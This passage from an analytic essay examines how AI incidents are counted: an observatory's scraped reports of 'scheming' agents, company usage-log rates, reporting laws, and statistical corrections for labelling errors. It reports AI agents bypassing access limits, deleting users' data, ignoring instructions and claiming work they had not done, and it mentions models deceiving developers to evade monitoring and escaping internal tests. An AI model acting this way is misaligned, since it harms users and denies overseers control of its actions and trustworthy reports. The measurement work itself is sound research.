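In the incidents included, AI agents ignored instructions, bypassed access limits, deleted data or claimed to have done work they hadn't. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that the more severe cases are hard to attribute to scheming, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions can also delete a database. Those cases still count as AI failures, even if they may not be scheming.

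The last step merged the 895 credible reports into 698 incidents. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then combined groups that named the same product and the same action within 60 days of each other. The deleted emails at Meta accounted for 112 posts, an eighth of the total. A final review of every group of three or more posts found, for example, that the software had merged six separate cases of Claude deleting someone's data.

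The review itself seems to have wrongly split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents. The study's appendix describes them as two reports of one deleted database, two reports of one wiped codebase, and a round-up of several agents' failures. The deleted database also appears to be the one that *Fortune* reported in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few such errors hardly change a total of 698, but they show that the dataset records when people posted about a failure, which can be long after it happened.

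### The 52-post validation

To choose a scoring model, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had two experts score 52 posts and compared nine language models' scores with the experts' consensus. The consensus was the average of the two experts' scores, unless they differed by more than two points, in which case the experts discussed the post. The experts' weighted kappa with each other was 0.70, while Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus. Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent of the nine models, with a kappa of 0.98 between its repeated runs.

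The study reports that Opus 4.6 exceeded human agreement, but it had the same advantage as the models in the MIT pilot, because its scores were up against a consensus. A third expert exactly as good as the first two would be expected to score

0.70 / √( (1 + 0.70) / 2 ) ≈ 0.76

against that consensus. Opus 4.6 therefore did about as well as another expert would have. Its score on new posts is probably a little lower, since the researchers picked the best of nine models on these same 52 posts.

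A larger problem is that the researchers chose the 52 posts to include every behaviour they were looking for, plus some posts that showed none. In the real data, only 0.49% of screened posts scored 5 or more. The 52 posts can't show how often the model wrongly accepts a post that should score lower, and an error rate of 0.1% on such posts would produce about 180 false reports, a fifth of the 895.

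### What the AI Incident Database missed

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured "only a small fraction" of their 698 scheming incidents, but they didn't quantify that fraction. The database's growth sets a rough upper limit. From November 2025 to April 2026 it added about 1.2 incidents a day, or about 180 over a period as long as the study's. Even if all 180 had been scheming incidents, that would be only about a quarter of the 698. The real fraction must be far smaller, because many of the database's new entries concern deepfakes and scams.

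The gap comes partly from differing definitions and partly from the preference for news stories in curated data. The AI Incident Database requires harm or near harm, and the Observatory doesn't, so many of the 698 cases wouldn't qualify even if an editor had seen them. To estimate how many the database missed, someone could draw 100 of the 698 at random, apply the database's rule to each, and check whether those that pass are in the database.

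The difference would still be large even if many of the labels were wrong. If half of the 698 were mistakes, about 350 would remain, and anyone studying how coding agents misbehave in ordinary use would learn more from those than from the AI Incident Database. The gap has not closed since. The Observatory recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026 alone, about twice the 148 of every kind that Atherton counts for May, June and July combined.

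### Testing the 4.9-fold rise

The study's most striking result is a trend. It compares the first 32 days of data with the last 32.

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

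Chance can't explain the rise, because the 95% interval for the growth runs from about 3.4-fold to 7-fold even after allowing for incidents clustering on certain days.

False alarms are a more serious possibility, since the Observatory has no measured false-positive rate. But if the model wrongly accepted a constant share of screened posts, the false incidents would have grown only 1.7-fold, the same as the number of posts. They would make the rise in real incidents look smaller than it was. At a rate of 0.1%, for example, about 31 of the first 65 incidents and 53 of the last 319 would be false, and the real incidents would have risen from 34 to 266, or 7.8-fold. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, ignoring duplicate posts.

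| Share of screened posts wrongly accepted | Real incidents, first period | Real incidents, last period | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| 0.05% | 49 | 292 | 5.9-fold |
| 0.10% | 34 | 266 | 7.8-fold |
| 0.15% | 18 | 239 | 13-fold |

The false-positive rate can't have been higher than about 0.21% in the first period, because at that rate all 65 incidents would be false. If it had stayed at that level, only about 110 of the 319 incidents in the last period would be false.

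A change in the false-positive rate could create a rise in recorded incidents. For the number of real incidents to have stayed at 34, the rate would have had to climb from 0.1% to 0.53%. That is a big change for one model with fixed instructions, but it is possible because the posts also changed. A craze for AI agents brings more staged screenshots and misunderstood errors. Two experts could settle the matter in days by reading all 384 incidents from the two periods without knowing their dates.

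Even if every incident is real, heavier use and more frequent reporting could have produced the rise. If the use of agents tripled and users became 60% more likely to post about an incident, the number of reported incidents would be 4.8 times as high with no change in how the models behaved.

Both changes are plausible. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released several models for agents during the study period. The email case then produced 112 posts in 17 days, all in or near the last period. Other users may have learned from it what to look for and that people would be interested.

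Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to rule out a general increase in talk about AI as the explanation for the rise in incidents. Using a statistical model, they estimated that incidents grew by about 47% a month. When they adjusted for the number of screened posts and of negative posts about AI, growth fell to about 27% a month but remained well beyond chance. The adjustments help, but neither accounts for how many agents were running or how readily users shared screenshots. They accept that more use or a change in reporting could explain the rise.

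The trend is therefore good evidence that more people were encountering and reporting this behaviour, but weak evidence that models had become more likely to produce it. Knowing that encounters and reports have increased may be enough for a government deciding whether to prepare for such incidents, but a developer deciding whether its new model is safer than the old one needs to know how often the behaviour occurs per use.

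### The Observatory after March 2026

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. July's rate was about ten incidents a day, about the same as in the study's last period, which had 319 incidents in 32 days. July may still have been a record for a calendar month.

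Growth of 47% a month from late February would have produced nearly 2,000 incidents in July, but the actual figure was about a sixth of that. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the total for 2026 had passed 1,600 by the time the July figure came out, so the monthly count seems to have levelled off in the spring, dipped in June and recovered in July.

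The levelling-off is as hard to interpret as the rise was. Models may have become better behaved, companies may have added safeguards, or users may have tired of posting about something that no longer surprised anyone. Eastern Eye notes that software developers posted most of this year's cases, so a change in one profession's habits could change the total. The Observatory still uses the study's definition of an incident, but any change to its search terms, scoring model or access to X would also affect the count.

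Publicity may have contributed to the jump in July. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covers reports of models escaping internal tests and hacking companies, including a disclosure that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made on 16 July. Users who read such stories may become more suspicious of their own agents. Daily counts would help test this explanation, because an increase that began before 16 July can't have been a reaction to the disclosure.

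The OECD monitor records all of the Observatory's July cases as one incident in *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, as it did with the original study.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues aptly compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report suspected reactions to medicines. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Schemes like this still help regulators, who can use a cluster of similar reports to decide which medicine to investigate. The comparison suggests using the Observatory's data the same way. Its ten incidents a day are few enough for a person to check each one and contact the user, so false alarms do much less harm than they would in a published total.

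### Rates from usage logs

An AI company's logs include the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so the company can calculate a failure rate.

OpenAI published rates of this kind in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. Newspaper reports could not have supplied these rates, because newspapers mostly cover such conversations after a death or a lawsuit.

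Shares this small are very sensitive to false alarms. If a typical user sends 25 messages a week and the software wrongly flags one message in 100,000, it would wrongly flag about 0.025% of users in a given week, which is more than a third of the figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations could change the numbers significantly.

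OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether users were in distress, so their agreement doesn't validate the estimates. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often they approved of a reply. If these were yes-or-no judgements, 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48 if each clinician approved of half the replies, but only 0.19 if each approved of 80%.

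The estimates count users rather than failures by ChatGPT. Someone who mentions suicide to it may have felt that way for months, and the reply may have helped. OpenAI also tested its updated model's answers in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and judged that 91% met its standards. It chose those conversations because they were difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary ones is probably lower than 9%, and multiplying 9% by 1.2 million users would probably overstate the weekly number of failures.

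*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring failure. It used automatic classification to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The figures were about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

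Experts would have struggled to produce these estimates by reading conversations. To find 100 of a kind that occurs once in 1,300, they would have to read about 130,000. The automatic labels must be extremely accurate, since wrongly flagging 1 conversation in 1,300 would produce the same rate even if there were no real cases. The labels also measure only the potential for harm, because a log can't show whether the user went on to believe or do something harmful.

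Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more disempowerment potential. People who are pleased with a conversation won't complain about it on X or contact a journalist. Both curated and scraped collections will therefore tend to miss this kind of failure, and company logs may be the only place to count it.

The study's finding about change over time is weaker than its finding about frequency. Disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that result comes from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, so it is subject to selection bias even though the sample size is known. Sharma and colleagues point out that better models may attract fewer complaints about simple mistakes, which would raise the share of all other conversations in the sample.

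Rates from different companies can't be compared until they use the same unit. OpenAI counts users per week, while Sharma and colleagues count conversations. If a problem occurs in 1 of every 1,300 conversations and each user has ten conversations a week, about 0.8% of users will encounter it in a given week, which is roughly ten times the rate per conversation.

### What outsiders can't check

Anyone with access to X could repeat the Observatory's search, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat OpenAI's estimates, because the company holds the conversations and decided which behaviours to count, which software to use and when to publish. A company whose rate went up could stop publishing it. Users' privacy is a good reason not to release the logs, but an independent auditor could still label a random sample under a confidentiality agreement.

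The logs that Sharma and colleagues studied also cover only the consumer service, so they leave out the businesses and software that connect to Claude directly. An agent like the one that deleted emails at Meta could therefore fail many times without affecting the published rates.

Companies appear to know about many more failures than the public does. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models behaved unexpectedly. The Observatory's total for the year is far smaller, at 1,600, although an "episode" in a company's files may be much smaller than an incident.

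A company's logs are the best available source on how often a failure occurs in one product, provided that the company publishes its classifier's error rates with the result. Public posts are more useful for comparing companies or spotting something that a company would rather not announce, even though they lack the total number of interactions needed to calculate a failure rate.

### How reporting laws change who is counted

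Mandatory reporting gives regulators some of what companies know without relying on the companies' goodwill. It also replaces the judgement of editors and journalists with legal definitions, which also have a large effect on what gets counted.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents once those rules apply to them. A serious incident leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider this too slow for an emergency response. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission's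 AI Office.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and materially increases catastrophic risk by doing so. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

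Very few of the Observatory's 698 incidents would pass these tests. Deleting the emails injured nobody and disrupted no infrastructure, and the agent disobeyed its user rather than deceiving its developer. Even a complete register built on either law could therefore omit almost all of the behaviour that the Observatory tracks. A discriminatory hiring system, on the other hand, could be reportable in the EU but go unmentioned on X because applicants never learn why they were rejected.

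Changing the reporting threshold can also change the number of reports, even if AI fails just as often and as badly as before. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, raising the threshold from $100,000 to $1 million removes 94% of the reports. Anyone comparing two jurisdictions, or one jurisdiction before and after an amendment, first has to apply the higher threshold to both sets of reports.

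Mandatory reporting also depends on what a company knows. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. It cautions that some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars automatically while others rely on hearing from customers or the police, so the first group may report more crashes because they learn of more. Similarly, an AI company that monitors its agents closely will have more incidents to report than one that doesn't. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they report would therefore make the careful company seem more dangerous.

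California also exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Researchers won't be able to tell from these summaries whether an incident is already in the AI Incident Database or among the Observatory's posts, so adding the state's number to either total could count the same failure twice.

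## Correcting large datasets with a small expert-labelled sample

A research team with enough money for a few thousand expert labels can use them to correct results from a large scraped dataset. Software labels every case, and experts label a random subset without seeing the software's answers. The team compares the two sets of labels on that subset to estimate the software's average error, then subtracts that error from the software's result for the whole dataset.

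### Removing the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the method its current name, though survey statisticians have long known the formula for averages as the "difference estimator". With N cases in the dataset and n in the expert-labelled subset, the estimate is

mean automatic label over all N cases + mean of (expert label − automatic label) over the n cases.

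If a label is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the mean automatic label is the share of cases that the software flags, and the rest of the formula corrects that share. However bad the software is, the estimate has no bias relative to the experts' labels, because the correction equals the software's error on average. The Rogan-Gladen correction can divide by a number close to zero when a classifier is poor, but this formula has no such divisor.

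RiskNet's model missed 46 incident reports among 2,000 test articles and wrongly flagged 16 others, so the correction is (46 − 16) / 2,000, or 1.5 percentage points. If the 2,000 articles were a random sample from an archive of several million, and the model flagged 8.15% of the archive, the corrected share of incident reports would be 9.65%.

The variance of the combined estimate is

Var(expert − automatic) / n + Var(automatic) / N,

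while the variance from the expert labels alone is Var(expert) / n. When N is much larger than n, the part divided by N hardly matters, and the combined estimate is more precise if

Var(expert − automatic) < Var(expert).

For RiskNet's test articles, the left side is 62 / 2,000 − 0.015², or 0.0308, and the right side is 0.0965 × 0.9035, or 0.0872. The variance falls about 2.8-fold, which makes the estimate from 2,000 expert labels as precise as one from roughly 5,700 expert labels alone. The 95% margin of error shrinks from ±1.3 to ±0.8 percentage points. In an archive of only 20,000 articles, the term divided by N would matter more, and the variance would fall 2.3-fold.

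As a rule of thumb, automatic labels for rare categories help if the software makes fewer errors (misses plus false alarms) than there are true cases. RiskNet's model made 62 errors for 193 true cases.

The subset has to come from the dataset that the team wants to correct. The team can check this by comparing the share the software flags in each. RiskNet's model flagged 8.15% of the test articles but about 5% of the articles it screened in the full run, so adding 1.5 points to the full run's share would not be justified. The software also can't have learned from the subset, or its errors there will be unusually small. The ten incidents in the MIT pilot meet neither requirement, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative picked them by category and then used them to revise its instructions. Its planned larger study could be used to correct the whole tracker if it draws incidents at random.

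*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a subset of 5% to 10% of the collection as typically enough. But precision depends mainly on the number of labels, not on the percentage. Five per cent of the 5.35 million articles that RiskNet's model screened is more than 260,000, far more than is needed to estimate an overall share. Ten per cent of CSET's 214 incidents is 21, which is too few for most purposes.

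### Choosing which cases experts read

When a category is rare, experts who label a random subset spend most of their time on articles outside it. In the earlier example of a million articles with 1,000 true cases, a random subset of 2,000 would contain two true cases on average. A classifier with RiskNet's error rates would flag about 9,600 of the million articles, including 762 of the true cases. It would make about nine times as many errors as there are true cases, so by the rule of thumb, the plain correction would make the estimate worse.

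*PPI++* (2023) prevents this by multiplying the automatic labels by a weight, both in the dataset-wide mean and in the correction. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the automatic labels. The method uses the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance. In this example that weight is about 0.08, so the automatic labels contribute very little.

Using the classifier to help choose the articles works much better. A team could have experts read about 290 of the flagged articles (3%) and 1,710 of the rest (0.17%), estimate the share of true cases in each group, and weight the two shares by the groups' sizes. If the classifier gives a confidence score, the team can also sample doubtful cases more heavily. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical case where 20,000 borderline articles contain 200 of the 238 cases that the classifier missed.

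| How the team uses 2,000 expert labels | Typical error in the estimated number of cases (true number: 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Random articles, plain correction | 2,120 |
| Random articles, expert labels alone | 710 |
| Random articles, correction with the best weight | 690 |
| More flagged articles than a random draw would give | 400 |
| More flagged and more borderline articles | 240 |

Confidence scores can also make the correction itself more precise. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that it matters whether researchers keep a language model's full set of probabilities or only its most likely answer. Keeping only the answer loses the difference between 51% and 99% confidence.

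Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, provide a general method for unequal sampling, called *design-based supervised learning*. It gives every case a new label:

prediction + (R / π) × (expert label − prediction).

R is 1 if an expert labelled the case and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability, set by the researchers, of sending that case to an expert. The prediction comes from a model trained on expert-labelled cases to guess the expert's answer from the automatic label and other details, such as the source or country. Researchers split the data into groups and predict the answers in each group with a model trained on the other groups, so that no case influences its own prediction. The average of the new labels is the estimated share.

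Suppose an expert reads an unflagged article that had a 1 in 579 chance of selection and finds a true case. If the prediction was 0, the article's new label is 579, because it represents 579 similar articles, nearly all of them unread. Over repeated samples, R / π averages 1, so the predictions cancel out and the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are badly wrong. When every case has the same chance of selection, the method reduces to the difference estimator with these predictions as the automatic labels.

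The method requires researchers to know each case's probability of selection and to give every case some chance of being selected. If experts read only flagged articles, the unflagged ones have no chance. Some cases can be certain to be selected. For example, to estimate total financial harm, experts could check every entry with a reported loss above $10 million and a random one in a hundred of the others.

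Small sampling probabilities make the estimate unstable. Among the 1,710 unflagged articles in the example, experts would find no missed case about two thirds of the time, and each one they did find would add 579 to the estimated count. This may be why design-based supervised learning sometimes performs poorly. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that this method and prediction-powered inference both generally beat expert labels alone, but on one dataset design-based supervised learning did worse than both prediction-powered inference and expert labels alone. The researchers found no clear cause, but mention the instability of weighted estimates as a remaining possibility.

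Egami and colleagues tested their method with only 100 expert labels per dataset. A language model labelled 78% of 500 texts about misinformation correctly, but the category's share estimated from its labels was off by 9 percentage points. The correction removed that bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 expert labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, the model labelled only 57% of texts correctly, and the estimated share was off by 35 points. The correction removed that bias too, but its typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone, so the automatic labels added almost nothing.

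As with the Rogan-Gladen correction, comparisons between countries or years can be wrong even after the total is corrected, because error rates can differ between them. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found a similar problem when language models labelled online conversations. The models' errors depended on where a comment stood in the conversation. Agreement with human labels didn't reveal this, and correcting for measured error rates didn't fix it. The paper recommends using the model to choose which comments people should label, then basing the result on the human labels. For incident data, that would mean having experts label enough incidents from each country or year the team wants to compare.

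### What happens without a correction

Many researchers skip the correction because their model seems accurate enough. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the models' labels with the one from human labels.

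Labels from the larger models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and labels from the smallest in about 50%, which is hardly better than the 53% from random labels. These figures average the error rate where the human labels showed no significant difference and the error rate where they showed one. GPT-4o's labels, for example, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

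High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and instructions had an F1 of 0.93 and still gave wrong conclusions half the time. Human agreement on a task didn't predict the risk either. Researchers could also choose a combination to get the result they want, because for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant one.

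Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. Baumann and colleagues treated the conclusion from human labels as the truth, but that conclusion also depends on chance, and errors were most common where it was borderline. The models they tested are also older than those now available. However, the researchers removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, and incident reports contain many such texts. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) also found that even frontier models disagree with one another, so two teams that label the same archive with different models can reach different results. After a proper correction, the choice of model mainly affects the precision of the estimate.

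Corrections reduced false discoveries in experiments by Baumann and colleagues. Uncorrected results showed a false difference 30% to 38% of the time, with or without some human labels mixed in. One correction method reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrected analyses missed real differences much more often, by up to 60 percentage points, because their more accurate margins of error were wider. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any combination with a model.

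That result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2.8-fold gain calculated for RiskNet, because the conditions were different. The models' average F1 was only about 0.2 on some tasks, and no dataset had more than 10,000 texts. Automatic labels are most useful when they are accurate and the archive is far too large for people to read. A team can check whether they would help in its own case by computing the two variances from a few hundred expert labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates two software packages, ppi_py and dsl, that carry out the corrections.

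### Errors that experts share

All of these methods treat the expert labels as correct. If experts miss the same incidents, the correction moves the software's estimate towards the experts' mistake. The weak agreement on severity in the MIT pilot suggests this is a practical problem for incident data.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) simulated 50,000 cases, of which two fallible coders labelled 10%. The software's uncorrected estimate of a category's share was off by 6 to 14 points. Correcting it with the coders' majority label reduced the bias to less than 1 point, but the 95% intervals were too narrow and contained the true value only 43% to 82% of the time. For the relationship between the category and another characteristic of the cases, the corrected estimates were still badly biased, and their intervals never contained the true value.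 A majority vote didn't help because both coders tended to mislabel the same difficult cases.

The bias in the overall share was small partly by luck, because the coders' misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. These errors would not cancel out if both coders followed a strict rule, such as CSET's requirement of clear evidence for discrimination.

Chew and Williams propose sending some of the coders' cases to a senior expert, whose decisions are used to correct the coders' labels. The corrected labels are then used to correct the software's. The senior expert should see more of the cases on which the coders disagree, but also some on which they agree, because coders can agree on a wrong label. Compared with using only the senior expert's labels, the method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% when the coders' labels were informative, but hardly at all when they were poor.

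They suggest that coders label 10% to 20% of the cases and that the senior expert review 10% to 25% of those. At the low end of both ranges, coders would label 5,000 of the 50,000 cases in their simulation, and the expert would review 500. But the senior expert's own bias remains in the result.

### Estimating the missing incidents

Correcting labels does nothing about the selection bias that Meng's identity describes, because the missing incidents have no labels to correct.

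*Capture-recapture* tries to estimate how many cases are missing. Biologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. With two incident databases, being in the first is the mark. If the databases hold n₁ and n₂ incidents and have m in common, the share of the second database that also appears in the first, m / n₂, estimates the share of all incidents that the first one caught, n₁ / N. Rearranging gives

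N = n₁n₂ / m.

Suppose one database has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 60 are in both. The estimated total is 400 × 300 / 60, or 2,000. Together the databases contain 640 different incidents, so about 1,360 are missing from both. The 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 1,600 to 2,400.

The formula assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. Databases that draw on the same newspapers break this assumption. Suppose there were 10,000 failures, of which newspapers covered 1,000. One database includes 40% of the covered failures and the other includes 30%, independently of each other. They hold 400 and 300 incidents, with 120 in common, so the formula gives a total of 1,000. This is the correct number of failures that newspapers covered, but it leaves out the other 9,000.

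The estimate falls further if some stories are more prominent than others. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 covered failures were famous, and the first database included 80% of those and 30% of the rest, while the second included 70% and 20%. The databases would still hold 400 and 300 incidents, but 160 would now be in both, and the estimated total would be 750.

Copying between databases has the same effect. AIAAIC has submitted incidents to the AI Incident Database, and RiskNet draws on both. If every incident in the AI Incident Database were also in RiskNet, the formula's estimated total would be the size of RiskNet. Comparing the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC would be less circular. Zhang and colleagues had to find the overlap between those two when they built their test data, but they published only a merged total of 1,752 incidents after screening.

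Some errors push the estimate up instead. If software recognised only 82% of the 60 shared incidents in the first example, as RiskNet's model does with matching pairs of reports, the estimated total would rise from 2,000 to about 2,440. The estimate would also be too high if editors skipped incidents that another database already has, or if the databases defined an incident differently. When these problems are small and the databases share sources, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum.

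A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as insurance claims, court files or company logs. The formula works if either list is a random sample of all failures, however biased the other is. A third list lets statisticians estimate some of the dependence between the lists, but failures that nobody notices can't enter any list. Capture-recapture can't recover those failures, just as label correction can't recover missed cases from articles that experts had no chance of reading.

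Capture-recapture also doesn't correct errors that experts share. If the editors of both databases wrongly believe that a certain kind of failure doesn't count as an AI incident, neither database will include it, and the formula's estimate of the total number of incidents will omit it too.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A team that only wants to know what share of an archive describes AI incidents should spend its money on expert labels, because the archive is the whole population. A team that wants to know about AI failures in general also has to pay for broader collection. Its average squared error is approximately

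Var(expert − automatic) / n + (coverage bias)².

More labels reduce only the random error. The table gives an invented example with RiskNet's labelling errors and a coverage bias that starts at 4 points. The budget pays for 4,000 expert labels. The team can give up 1,000 of them to add a neglected source, such as local newspapers in another language, and each added source removes a quarter of the remaining coverage bias.

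| Expert labels | New sources | Random error | Coverage bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.3 points | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.3 points | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.4 points | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.6 points | 1.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 0 | 4 | Almost none | 1.3 points | Up to 2.8 points |

The best of these plans spends three quarters of the money on collection. Spending all of it on collection is worse, because without expert labels the software's bias of 1.5 points remains and can add to the coverage bias. If the coverage bias had started at only half a point, an even split would have been best.

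Nobody knows the coverage bias for AI incidents, so part of the budget should go towards measuring it. The team could take failures from an independent source, such as an audit of randomly chosen companies or public agencies, and check how many are in its dataset. If the dataset contains 12 of 100 frauds from the audit but only 3 of 100 wrongful refusals of benefits, frauds are about four times as likely to be recorded. The 95% interval for that ratio is wide, from about 1.2 to 14, but the team would still know that its next source should cover wrongful refusals.
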